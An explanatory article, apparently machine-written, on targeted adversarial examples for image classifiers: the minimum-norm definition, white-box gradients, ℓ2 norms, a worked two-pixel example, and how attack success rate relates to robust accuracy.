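# Targeted adversarial examples as smallest perturbations: the top-1 definition, white-box access, correctly classified inputs and norms

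## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand. If the attacker wants a photograph of a pig to be labelled "airliner", the label "dog" is also wrong, but the attack has failed. The standard definition, which goes back to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, requires the smallest alteration that produces the chosen label. It also assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and starts from an input that the model classifies correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

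### Pictures as lists of numbers

Three datasets are common in this research. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, with one class for each digit from 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet contains more than 14 million labelled photographs, but in papers on attacks the name usually refers to the 1,000-class subset that the annual ImageNet challenge made standard.

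Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes how the dataset's files store a picture as numbers. Each picture of 32 × 32 pixels takes up 3,072 bytes, first the 1,024 red values row by row, then the 1,024 green ones, then the blue. A byte stores a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The picture is now a vector x, an ordered list of n numbers, where n = 3,072.

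ImageNet pictures are larger. Networks commonly take a square of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. Zhang and Wu (2019) write the input in this form in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*. The input x can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, where a nearby point is a picture with nearly the same pixel values.

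Many networks rescale the 0-to-1 values before using them. A typical ImageNet model subtracts an average from each colour channel and then divides by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for a library of attack software, puts this step inside the model, so the attacker still works with ordinary pixel values. This matters when comparing the sizes of changes, because the same change is about 4.4 times as large when measured after the division.

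### From logits to a label

A trained classifier is a fixed function. It takes the vector x and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each label. In a neural network, the function consists of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear operation, most often one that replaces negative values with zero (a "ReLU"). The networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) have 11 to 19 such layers and 133 to 144 million parameters. Their last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per ImageNet class. Training sets the parameters, which don't change afterward, so the same picture always gives the same logits.

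Logits can be negative or larger than 1, and they do not add up to anything in particular. To get something that looks like probabilities, most classifiers pass them through the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With m labels and logits z₁ to zₘ, the probability for label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ)).

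Suppose that a classifier with only three labels gives some picture these (invented) logits:

| Label | Logit z | exp(z) | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.705 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.259 |
| truck | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.035 |

Cat comes first in every column because neither step can change the order. The exponential function always gives a larger result for a larger number, and the division then shrinks all the results by the same factor. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that finding the most probable class therefore doesn't require computing the softmax.

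The probabilities are much less stable than their order. Multiplying all three logits by ten raises the probability of cat from 0.705 to about 0.99995, while the label remains cat. Adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A gap of 1.0, as between cat and dog, always means that one label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. To change the label, an attacker therefore has to close a gap between logits, and the reported probability is a poor guide to how hard that will be.

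The last step is the argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. For the table, it returns "cat". This is the classifier's predicted label, more often called its top-1 prediction in the adversarial literature.

The argmax always returns a label from the list, even when none fits. For example, CIFAR-10 has separate classes for automobiles and big trucks, and Krizhevsky notes that neither includes pickup trucks. A CIFAR-10 classifier given an image of a pickup truck will still output one of its ten classes.

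The true label of a picture is the one the dataset records for it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes ImageNet's photographs, which came from Flickr and other search engines and which people labelled by hand, each with exactly one of 1,000 labels. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may contain two of the listed objects, but only one is recorded as the true label. "Correct" therefore means matching the dataset's label, which is usually but not always what a person looking at the picture would say.

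Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures whose top-1 prediction equals the true label. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained on ImageNet in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* had a top-1 error of 39.7%, so its clean accuracy was 60.3%. Its top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five highest scores, was 17.7%. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then. Neither error rate measures how a network behaves on pictures that someone has altered on purpose.

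### Which way to change each pixel

An attacker needs to know how the logits change when the pixels change, and can estimate this from the gradient when the changes are small. The derivative of one logit, such as the one for dog, with respect to one of the n pixel values is the rate at which the logit rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 0.3, increasing the value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003, and if it is −0.3, decreasing the value by 0.01 has the same effect. The gradient is the list of all n derivatives and has the same shape as the image. The sign of each derivative gives the direction to move that pixel value to raise the logit, and its magnitude shows how much the value matters.

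One could estimate the gradient by shifting one pixel value at a time by the smallest step an 8-bit image allows, rerunning the network and noting the difference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a step of this size as a coarse approximation of the gradient. A 224 × 224 picture would take 150,528 extra runs, one for each pixel value. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives of one logit in a single backward pass.

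Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of a logit with respect to each pixel, working from the logit back towards the pixels. Suppose a toy network takes two pixel values, its first layer computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and the logit is z = 3h. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, this gives h = 0.8 and z = 2.4. The logit rises by 3 for each unit of h, while h rises by 2 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂. Multiplying along each path gives derivatives of 6 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Raising x₁ to 0.61 confirms the first, since h becomes 0.82 and z becomes 2.46, an increase of 0.06, which is 6 × 0.01. In a real network, many paths lead from each pixel to each logit. Backpropagation adds up their contributions without tracing each path separately, because it computes each layer's derivatives once and reuses them for the layer before.

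Training relies on the same procedure, but it holds the pictures fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to adjust the weights. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the picture, so the attack doesn't change the model. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* does this with a network already trained on ImageNet.

Simonyan and colleagues used these gradients to find out which parts of a photograph a class score depended on, and their reasoning also applies to attacks. A logit is a complicated function of the picture, but a linear function approximates it well close to a given picture, so the new logit is roughly the old one plus, for each pixel value, the derivative times the change. They worked with logits rather than softmax probabilities because a label's probability can rise merely through a fall in the other labels'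 scores. In the table above, lowering dog's logit from 1.0 to 0 raises the probability of cat from 0.705 to 0.844, although cat's own logit stays the same. This is a problem for someone trying to visualize the network's representation of a cat, but it helps an attacker, who can lower the current top label's logit as usefully as raise the target's.

The linear approximation is accurate only near the input where the gradient was computed. In the toy network, it gives a logit of −0.6 when x₁ is lowered from 0.6 to 0.1, but the true value is 0 because the ReLU sets negative values to 0. An attacker who takes large steps will therefore often get a different result from the one the approximation gives.

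The gradient does not reliably pick out what a person would call features of the object. Plain gradients, drawn as images, mostly look like noise, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) calls their correlation with the regions that people find meaningful rough at best. The gradient sometimes comes close, though. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) reports an example, from a modified version of the gradient, in which colouring the clouds of a photograph bluer would raise the logits.

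### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the picture. It is itself a list of n numbers, written δ (delta), some positive and some negative, and the altered picture is x + δ. To speak of a small or a smallest perturbation one needs a single number for its size. The most familiar choice is the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance extended to n dimensions:

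‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

There are other norms, and they can rank the same perturbations differently, but the Euclidean one is enough to begin with.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) note that switching one greyscale pixel from full-on to full-off is a change with an L2 norm of 1.0. Shifting each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture by one brightness level, 1/255, gives a norm of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. A faint change everywhere can therefore have a larger L2 norm than an extreme change to one pixel. The same one-level shift on a CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of only about 0.22 because the picture has fewer values, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it comes from.

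Faint changes spread over the whole picture can be very effective because their tiny effects on the target's logit add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the logit's 150,528 derivatives is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker shifts every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the logit, the total increase under the linear approximation is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. With random directions, most of the effects would cancel, and the logit would typically move by about 0.015. Both perturbations have the same Euclidean norm and would probably look like the same faint grain.

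Real networks behave at least somewhat like this. In what they call an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made the ImageNet network Inception v3 misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change they describe as impossible to see. Slides from a course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, show the pig mentioned earlier. The classifier gives "pig" 91%, and after a noise pattern multiplied by 0.005 is added, it gives "airliner" 99%. The caption says the noise is not random.

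Whether the pig was a targeted example depends on the attacker's goal, which can't be determined from the two pictures alone. The attack was targeted if the attacker set out to get "airliner". It was untargeted if the attacker only wanted the classifier to stop labeling the image "pig" and "airliner" happened to come up. An untargeted attacker can stop as soon as any wrong label has the highest logit, while a targeted attacker has to make one particular logit the highest. Raising that logit is not always enough, because the same perturbation can raise others. In the table of logits above, a perturbation that adds 1.5 to dog's score but also adds 0.6 to cat's leaves cat in front, 2.6 to 2.5.

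Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the closest result, though they say the shortcut is often less accurate. With 1,000 classes, the smallest untargeted perturbation for a picture is the smallest of 999 targeted ones, one for each wrong label, so it is never larger than the perturbation a particular target requires.

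## The definition as a minimisation problem

Take one picture x with true label y, one trained classifier f and one chosen label t. Finding a targeted adversarial example then means solving this problem for δ:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ  
subject to argmax f(x + δ) = t  
and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where t ≠ y. Zhang and Wu state it in almost exactly these terms. Only δ is unknown. The picture, the target and the classifier's parameters stay fixed, and so does p, which selects the norm (p = 2 gives the Euclidean one).

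The top line ranks the perturbations that satisfy the constraints in the other two. Some papers minimise the squared norm instead, which gives the same δ because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers.

The argmax constraint requires the target class to rank first, so a perturbation that lifts it from 500th place to second fails. Any lead is enough, even a thousandth of a logit, whatever the model's confidence in the target, and the true label may well come second.

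The last line is the box constraint, which keeps x + δ a valid picture, so a pixel value already at 1 cannot go up. Since the constraint only removes candidates, it can make the minimum larger but never smaller. It still allows values that an 8-bit file cannot store, such as 0.5003. Carlini and Wagner solve the problem with continuous values and then round each one to the nearest of the 256 levels. Rounding makes the result slightly worse, and where that matters they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

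The condition t ≠ y excludes a trivial case. If the classifier labels x correctly and the target is the correct label, then δ = 0 satisfies every constraint.

The problem sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. Suppose the attacker starts from a photograph of a pig and wants the classifier to label it "airliner". For any real photograph that the classifier labels "airliner", the difference between the two photographs is a δ that satisfies both constraints. The targeted distance, the norm of the smallest perturbation that works, therefore can't exceed the distance to the nearest such photograph. The definition is interesting because, for neural networks, the minimum turned out to be far smaller than that.

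### The first statement and the first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first posed this problem, using the ℓ2 norm, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wrote D(x, l) for the closest picture to x that the classifier labels l, chosen arbitrarily if several are equally close. If the classifier already labels x as l, then D(x, l) is x and the task is trivial. (The paper prints D(x, f(x)) = f(x), but the right-hand side should be x, because D gives a picture and f(x) is a label.) Their condition compares the target with the classifier's label for x, whereas t ≠ y compares it with the true label. The two conditions are the same when x is correctly classified.

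They considered D hard to compute exactly and approximated it, so their distances are the sizes of the perturbations an algorithm found. The true minima may be smaller.

On ImageNet they attacked AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, and made it classify a set of randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich". They report an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples but don't define the measure alongside it. If it is the one they use for MNIST, the root-mean-square change per pixel value, a typical change was about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps, and the ℓ2 norm for a picture with 150,528 values would be about 2.5.

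The MNIST results are easier to interpret. They give, for each of six models, the average minimum distortion that reduced its accuracy on the training set to 0%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying the root-mean-square figure by √784 = 28 gives the ℓ2 norm in the last column. "Weight decay" is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion | As an ℓ2 norm |
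|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax layer | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Higher accuracy does not imply larger adversarial perturbations here. The linear model with the heaviest weight decay misclassifies a fifth of the test digits, yet changing its predictions takes the largest perturbations, more than twice the size of those that change the predictions of the two ordinary networks.

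Size alone doesn't explain the effect either. The perturbations computed for the network with layers of 100 units averaged 0.058 and caused an error every time. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

These are small models from 2013. The MNIST column records how much the images had to change to lose their correct label, but not which wrong label they got, so its values are closer to untargeted distances than to targeted ones.

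### One inequality per rival label

An equation that involves an argmax is awkward to work with, because the argmax returns a label and gives no hint of how near the target is to winning. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, replaces it with one inequality for each label other than the target:

zᵢ(x + δ) − zₜ(x + δ) ≤ 0 for every i ≠ t,

where zᵢ is the logit of label i. On ImageNet this makes 999 inequalities. They all hold exactly when the largest of the left-hand sides is zero or less, so a single condition can replace them:

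max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x + δ), minus zₜ(x + δ), ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the best rival's logit minus the target's, where the best rival is the label other than the target with the highest logit at the current picture. An attacker can use gradients to reduce this difference gradually. If the classifier is right about the original picture, the best rival is the true label at the start, but it can change during the attack.

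The sign "≤" lets the target tie for first place. In software, argmax has to break ties, and it usually returns whichever tied label comes first in the list. The choice between "at least as high" and "strictly higher" decides whether a smallest perturbation exists. If ties count, the set of pictures on which the target wins includes its boundary, because logits change continuously with the pixels, and so one of those pictures is nearest to x. If ties don't count, the set excludes that boundary, and every successful perturbation has a slightly smaller one that also succeeds, so the attacker can approach the minimum but never reach it. This hardly matters in practice. In *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (2020), Chan recommends aiming for equality and then adding a tiny extra step. With 8-bit pictures, a smallest perturbation exists under either definition, because there are only finitely many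 pictures and one must be the closest.

The pictures that satisfy the inequalities form a region, and the ℓ2 problem is to find the point of that region nearest to x. For a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels, each inequality cuts the space along a flat surface. The resulting region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so it has exactly one nearest point to x in ℓ2. The region outside a given label is generally not convex even for a linear classifier, and Chan concludes that targeted attacks are easier to analyse than untargeted ones. In a neural network, the target's region need not be convex either. It can have dents or consist of separate pieces, and two pieces may be equally far from x, so the problem can have several minimisers.

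### A two-pixel example in the ℓ2 norm

A classifier with two pixel values and three labels is small enough to solve by hand. Let the logits be

- 2x₁ for label y,
- 2x₂ for label t,
- x₁ + 1.2x₂ for label c.

The picture is (0.8, 0.3), its true label is y, and the attacker wants the classifier to predict t. The logits are initially 1.6 for y, 0.6 for t and 1.16 for c, so the classifier correctly predicts y.

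Moving the input to the nearest point where t ties with y can fail, because a third label may score higher there. For two linear logits, the distance to their boundary is the difference between them divided by the norm of that difference's gradient. Here y's logit exceeds t's by 2x₁ − 2x₂, which equals 1.0 at the input and has gradient (2, −2), with norm 2.83. The distance is 1.0 / 2.83 = 0.354, and the nearest boundary point is (0.55, 0.55). There y and t both score 1.1, but c scores 0.55 + 0.66 = 1.21, so the classifier outputs c and the attack fails.

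The target t must also score at least as high as c, which requires 2x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1.2x₂, or x₁ ≤ 0.8x₂. Any valid picture that meets this condition also satisfies x₁ ≤ x₂, so t scores at least as high as y too. At the starting point, c's score exceeds t's by 0.56. The gradient of this difference is (1, −0.8), with norm 1.281, so the distance to the boundary x₁ = 0.8x₂ is 0.56 / 1.281 = 0.437.

For label c, the binding constraint is that its score must reach the score of y. The score of y is 0.44 higher, and the gradient of the difference between the two scores is (1, −1.2), which has norm 1.562, so the distance is 0.44/1.562 = 0.282.

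| Picture | Distance from start | y | t | c | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.800, 0.300) | 0 | 1.600 | 0.600 | 1.160 | y |
| (0.620, 0.516) | 0.282 | 1.239 | 1.033 | 1.239 | y and c tie |
| (0.550, 0.550) | 0.354 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.210 | c |
| (0.459, 0.573) | 0.437 | 0.917 | 1.146 | 1.146 | t and c tie |

All four pictures lie inside the box, so the box constraint has no effect here.

The targeted distance is 0.437 for t and 0.282 for c. Any picture that is no longer labelled y has one of the other labels, so the untargeted distance is the minimum of the targeted distances over the wrong labels, here 0.282. The smallest perturbation that produces t is 55% larger than the smallest that produces any error.

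The untargeted attack requires the true label's logit to be no higher than the maximum of the others. Chan's slides mistakenly use the minimum, which would force y into last place. At (0.620, 0.516), the untargeted attack has reached its boundary even though the true label still outscores t.

Moving further in a direction that works can also make the attack fail. Suppose the attacker wants c and moves from the start in a straight line through (0.620, 0.516). The attack succeeds just past a distance of 0.282. At 0.446 the picture enters the region of t, and the attack fails from there on because the label, though wrong, is not c.

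A classifier may also have a label that no attack can reach. If we add a fourth label with the logit x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, its logit is lower than that of c on every valid picture. The new label therefore never comes first, and its minimisation problem has no solution. By convention, its targeted distance is infinite.

Some work that measures robustness uses "targeted" more loosely. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the minimum-norm problem in its untargeted form, which accepts any label except the true one. In their targeted runs, the chosen class only guides the search, and any misclassification found along the way counts as a success. By that rule, the failed attempt at (0.55, 0.55) would be a success with a perturbation of size 0.354, even though it doesn't meet the definition used here, which requires the top-1 prediction to be t.

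### Minimum norm, fixed budget and penalty

An attacker wants a small perturbation and a low rival's lead, and these two aims conflict. There are three common ways to settle the conflict, all of which can keep the box constraint:

| Form | Quantity to minimise | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | Size of δ | The target must come first |
| Fixed-budget | Rival's lead over the target | Size of δ is at most ε |
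| Penalised | Size of δ plus λ times the rival's lead | The weight λ |

The minimum-norm form is the oldest. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls it the "min-radius form" and the fixed-budget one the "max-loss form", and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) sorts attacks into the same two families. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) use the fixed-budget form in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They start from a correctly classified image and maximise the classifier's training loss over all perturbations of norm at most ε. Their attack is untargeted, and a targeted one would minimise the loss for the target class t instead.

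In the two-pixel example, a budget of ε = 0.4 is too small to make t the top class. The attacker can only bring t's score within 0.048 of c's. With ε = 0.5, t's score exceeds c's by 0.080, but the perturbation is larger than necessary. At ε = 0.437, the solution is the minimum-norm perturbation.

This link between the two forms also holds for neural networks, as long as both problems are solved exactly. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the lowest achievable lead can't rise as ε grows. The smallest ε at which it reaches zero is the targeted distance. A perturbation that solves the fixed-budget problem at that ε makes the target tie for first place. Its norm must be ε, because otherwise a smaller budget would have sufficed, so it also solves the minimum-norm problem. The argument needs continuous logits but not convexity.

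Scionis and colleagues define robust accuracy at ε as the share of pictures whose smallest untargeted perturbation is larger than ε. Suppose the smallest perturbations for five pictures have the (invented) sizes 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 marks a picture that the classifier already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0.1, 40% at ε = 0.4 and 20% at ε = 0.6. Computing these sizes once for a test set gives robust accuracy at every ε, while a fixed-budget attack gives it at only one ε and has to be run again for each other value.

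Accuracy under attack can fall quickly as the allowed perturbation grows. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested a linear classifier on MNIST that had an accuracy of 92.68% on unaltered digits. They used a one-step attack in which ε caps the change to any single pixel. Accuracy was 85.56% at ε = 0.01, 16.62% at 0.05 and 0.44% at 0.1. Reporting only the result at ε = 0.01 would make the classifier look fairly robust.

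The choice of ε also affects comparisons between models, since one model can hold up better against small perturbations and another against large ones. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε from the reference value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, 17 defences moved by at least five places on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm. This favours the minimum-norm form for measurement, because it gives results across all values of ε. The fixed-budget form suits an attacker with a firm limit on how much a picture may change, who needs the result only at that limit.

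### When a penalty gives the same answer

The penalised form drops the hard constraint, so standard gradient methods can handle it, but someone has to choose the weight λ. Chan says in his lectures that all three forms give the same optimum with suitable settings. In *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (2020), he works out the penalised solution for a linear classifier with two labels, using the squared ℓ2 norm. The perturbation points straight at the boundary, and λ sets its length.

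The two-pixel example behaves in the same way for the values of λ that matter. Minimising ‖δ‖₂² plus λ times the rival's lead gives these results:

- With λ = 0.6 the picture moves to (0.5, 0.54), a distance of 0.384, where c still wins.
- With λ = 0.683 it stops on the boundary, at the true minimum of 0.437.
- With λ = 1 it goes on to (0.3, 0.7), a distance of 0.640, because the penalty keeps rewarding a bigger win for t after t has already won.

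Clipping the penalty at zero removes the overshoot, because widening the target class's margin after it has won no longer lowers the penalty. If the penalty is λ times the lead or zero, whichever is larger, every λ above 0.683 gives the same perturbation of size 0.437. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a similar clipped lead. Chan describes the result as a soft version of the minimum-norm problem, in which the penalty for missing the target is finite instead of infinite.

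All this relies on a linear classifier, for which the problem is convex. In a neural network, a small step past the boundary may bring a sudden large gain for the target, and then the unclipped penalty can skip the minimum-norm solution whatever the weight. Suppose for simplicity that the attacker has only three options:

| Option | Size | Rival's lead | Size + λ × lead | With the lead clipped at zero |
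|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 | λ | λ |
| Smallest success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger success | 2 | −3 | 2 − 3λ | 2 |

The smallest success has the lowest total in the fourth column only if λ is at least 1, to beat "no change", and at most 1/3, to beat the larger success. No λ meets both conditions. The attacker makes no change if λ is below 1/2 and picks a perturbation twice as large as necessary if λ is above 1/2. With clipping, the smallest success has the lowest total for any λ above 1.

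*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a continuous example of the same failure. On the interval from 0 to π/2, the function cos(x) + λ sin(x) is concave for every λ ≥ 0, so its minimum is always at an endpoint, while the solution of the constrained problem lies in the interior. In general, minimising a fixed weighted sum can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is the curve with straight lines drawn across its dents. If the wanted solution lies in a dent, no choice of λ will find it.

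Szegedy and colleagues recognised this weakness in their method. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for the target, and wrote that this would be exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks. With more than two labels, it can be slightly inexact even for convex losses. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the target's softmax probability. It is convex for a linear classifier, but it penalises the scores of all the other labels, including those already below the target's. In the two-pixel example it penalises y as well as c, and the smallest successful perturbation it yields has a norm of 0.438, where the true minimum is 0.437. The error is tiny here, but it is not guaranteed to be tiny in other cases.

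The equivalence is more reliable when the penalty is clipped. Carlini and Wagner assert that some weight λ gives the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. For a clipped lead this is true under mild conditions, even without convexity, because when λ is large enough, any remaining lead adds more to the objective than the extra perturbation needed to close it. But the result applies only to the global minimum of the penalised problem, and gradient methods can stop at a local minimum.

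Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with weights from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 it rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary, whereas an exact solver would have returned the same minimum for every sufficiently large weight. Their explanation is that a large weight makes the first steps greedy, so the search moves in whichever direction lowers the lead fastest and ignores the distance. They therefore look for the smallest weight that still works. The perturbation it gives is within 5% of the one from the best weight in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Both figures use the same algorithm's best result over different weights as the reference, and that result may itself be larger than the true minimum.

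The fixed-budget form also depends on the solver, because its exact link to the minimum-norm problem assumes that the attacker finds the lowest possible lead within the budget. If the search stops early at some ε, the attack can fail even though a perturbation of that size would have worked, which makes the picture look more robust than it is.

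## Why attacks start from correctly classified inputs

The minimisation problem makes sense for almost any picture, but researchers usually solve it only for pictures that the model already labels correctly. Zhang and Wu mention this restriction when they set up the problem, and Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) also assume it in *QuadAttacK*, which extends that work. The correctly classified set contains the test inputs whose top-1 prediction equals the true label before any perturbation.

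Starting only from correctly classified inputs is a measurement choice, not a limit on what an attacker can do. An attacker who wants the model to output "airliner" has no reason to care whether the model classified the original input correctly.

### Misclassified inputs and zero distances

Suppose a classifier labels an unmodified photograph of a cat "dog". An untargeted attacker wants any label except "cat", so the smallest perturbation is δ = 0. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, call this solution trivial. δ = 0 also works for a targeted attacker whose target is "dog". If the target is "truck", the attacker needs a nonzero perturbation, but it only replaces one wrong label with another. Attacks therefore start from correctly classified inputs, because a perturbation is shown to do harm only when it changes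 a correct label to a wrong one.

Zero distances also distort averages. Carlini and Wagner's best-case attack tries every wrong label and reports the easiest. They note that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, this attack needs a change of 0 in 20% of cases.

A classifier with ten labels that gets 800 of 1,000 test pictures right already gives the other 200 a wrong label, so their easiest target needs a perturbation of zero. If the easiest target needs a perturbation of 0.50 on average for the 800, including the other 200 lowers the mean to 800 × 0.50 / 1,000 = 0.40. It also lowers the median, from about the 400th smallest of the 800 positive perturbations to about the 300th.

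The effect is much smaller if the attacker picks a wrong label at random. Each misclassified picture has nine wrong labels, and the model already predicts one of them, so about 200 / 9 ≈ 22 of the 200 distances are zero. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the expected number is 0.2. The other misclassified pictures have positive distances, but these measure how far each picture is from getting a different wrong label.

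The mean of 0.40 is hard to interpret because it mixes the model's error rate with the distances for the pictures it classifies correctly. A model that made fewer mistakes could have a higher mean even if changing its correct predictions took exactly the same perturbations.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two common measures differ in how they treat inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, and it normally covers only correctly classified inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of norm at most ε, so an input that the model misclassifies from the start lowers robust accuracy at every ε.

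*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines both kinds of measure side by side and attacks only the correctly classified pictures. For an untargeted attack within the budget ε, the two are then linked by

estimated robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

An attack's estimate of robust accuracy can be too high but never too low, because the attack may miss perturbations that exist. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks under the usual norms, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

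The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 pictures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 800 | 950 |
| Made wrong by the attack | 600 | 741 |
| Attack success rate | 75% | 78% |
| Correct after the attack | 200 | 209 |
| Robust accuracy (estimated) | 20.0% | 20.9% |

Model A has the lower attack success rate, but model B gives more correct answers both with and without an attack, so someone choosing a model to deploy would normally prefer B. The success rate is more useful for studying how easily a correct prediction breaks. *RobustBlack* uses it because robust accuracy also depends on how accurate the model was before the attack.

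A low attack success rate can be misleading on its own. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is correct on a tenth of the test set, and no perturbation can change the label. Its attack success rate is therefore 0%, but its robust accuracy is only 10%, which shows that it is a poor classifier.

Papers sometimes conflate adversarial accuracy and attack success rate. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a new robustness score, sets adversarial accuracy equal to 1 minus the attack success rate. If the success rate covers only correctly classified pictures, this formula gives 25% for model A instead of 20%. The formula works if the model's clean accuracy is 100%, or if the success rate counts pictures the model misclassified before the attack as successes. A reader therefore has to check the denominator before comparing success rates from two papers.

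Recent practice is still mixed. Scionis and colleagues compute robust accuracy over all inputs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* points out that the area under the curve, which summarizes robust accuracy over many budgets, then depends on clean accuracy, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison between models whose clean accuracies differ.

Sometimes only the attacked pictures are available, not the originals. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) then estimates the success rate by using a similar set of clean pictures instead. To check the method, the researchers applied it to 36 models and 19 attacks for which they also had the originals. It underestimated the true success rate by 3.09 percentage points on average, because some perturbations turn a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets part of the drop in accuracy. If an attack on model A broke 600 of its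 800 right answers but also corrected 25 wrong ones, accuracy would fall from 80% to 22.5%, and the success rate would appear to be about 72% instead of 75%.

### What a failed targeted attack leaves open

The formula above doesn't work with the success rate of a targeted attack. Suppose an attack on model A reaches a randomly chosen label for 30% of the correctly classified pictures. Multiplying 80% by 70% gives 56%, but this doesn't estimate robust accuracy, because the attack may have given many of the remaining 70% another wrong label.

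Zhang and Wu's results for ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, show how much the success rates of untargeted and targeted attacks can differ. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, succeeded on 80.7% of the pictures when any wrong label counted, but on 0.46% when it had to produce a randomly chosen target label. Judging robustness by the targeted attack alone would make the network seem almost invulnerable.

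Even if the failed attack left the true label in first place, an attack aimed at a different label might have succeeded. In the two-pixel example, a budget of 0.4 is too small to produce t but more than enough to produce c. The input is therefore not robust at 0.4, even though an attacker who tries only t will always fail. Estimating robust accuracy with targeted attacks requires trying every wrong label, or at least counting any misclassification found along the way, as Scionis and colleagues do.

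The search can also miss an adversarial example that exists. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran an untargeted attack on 700 photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. One run succeeded on 88.71% of them, and the best of five runs succeeded on 92.43%. About 26 photographs were therefore not robust at that budget even though the first run failed on them, and more runs might have succeeded on others.

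### Every model gets its own test set

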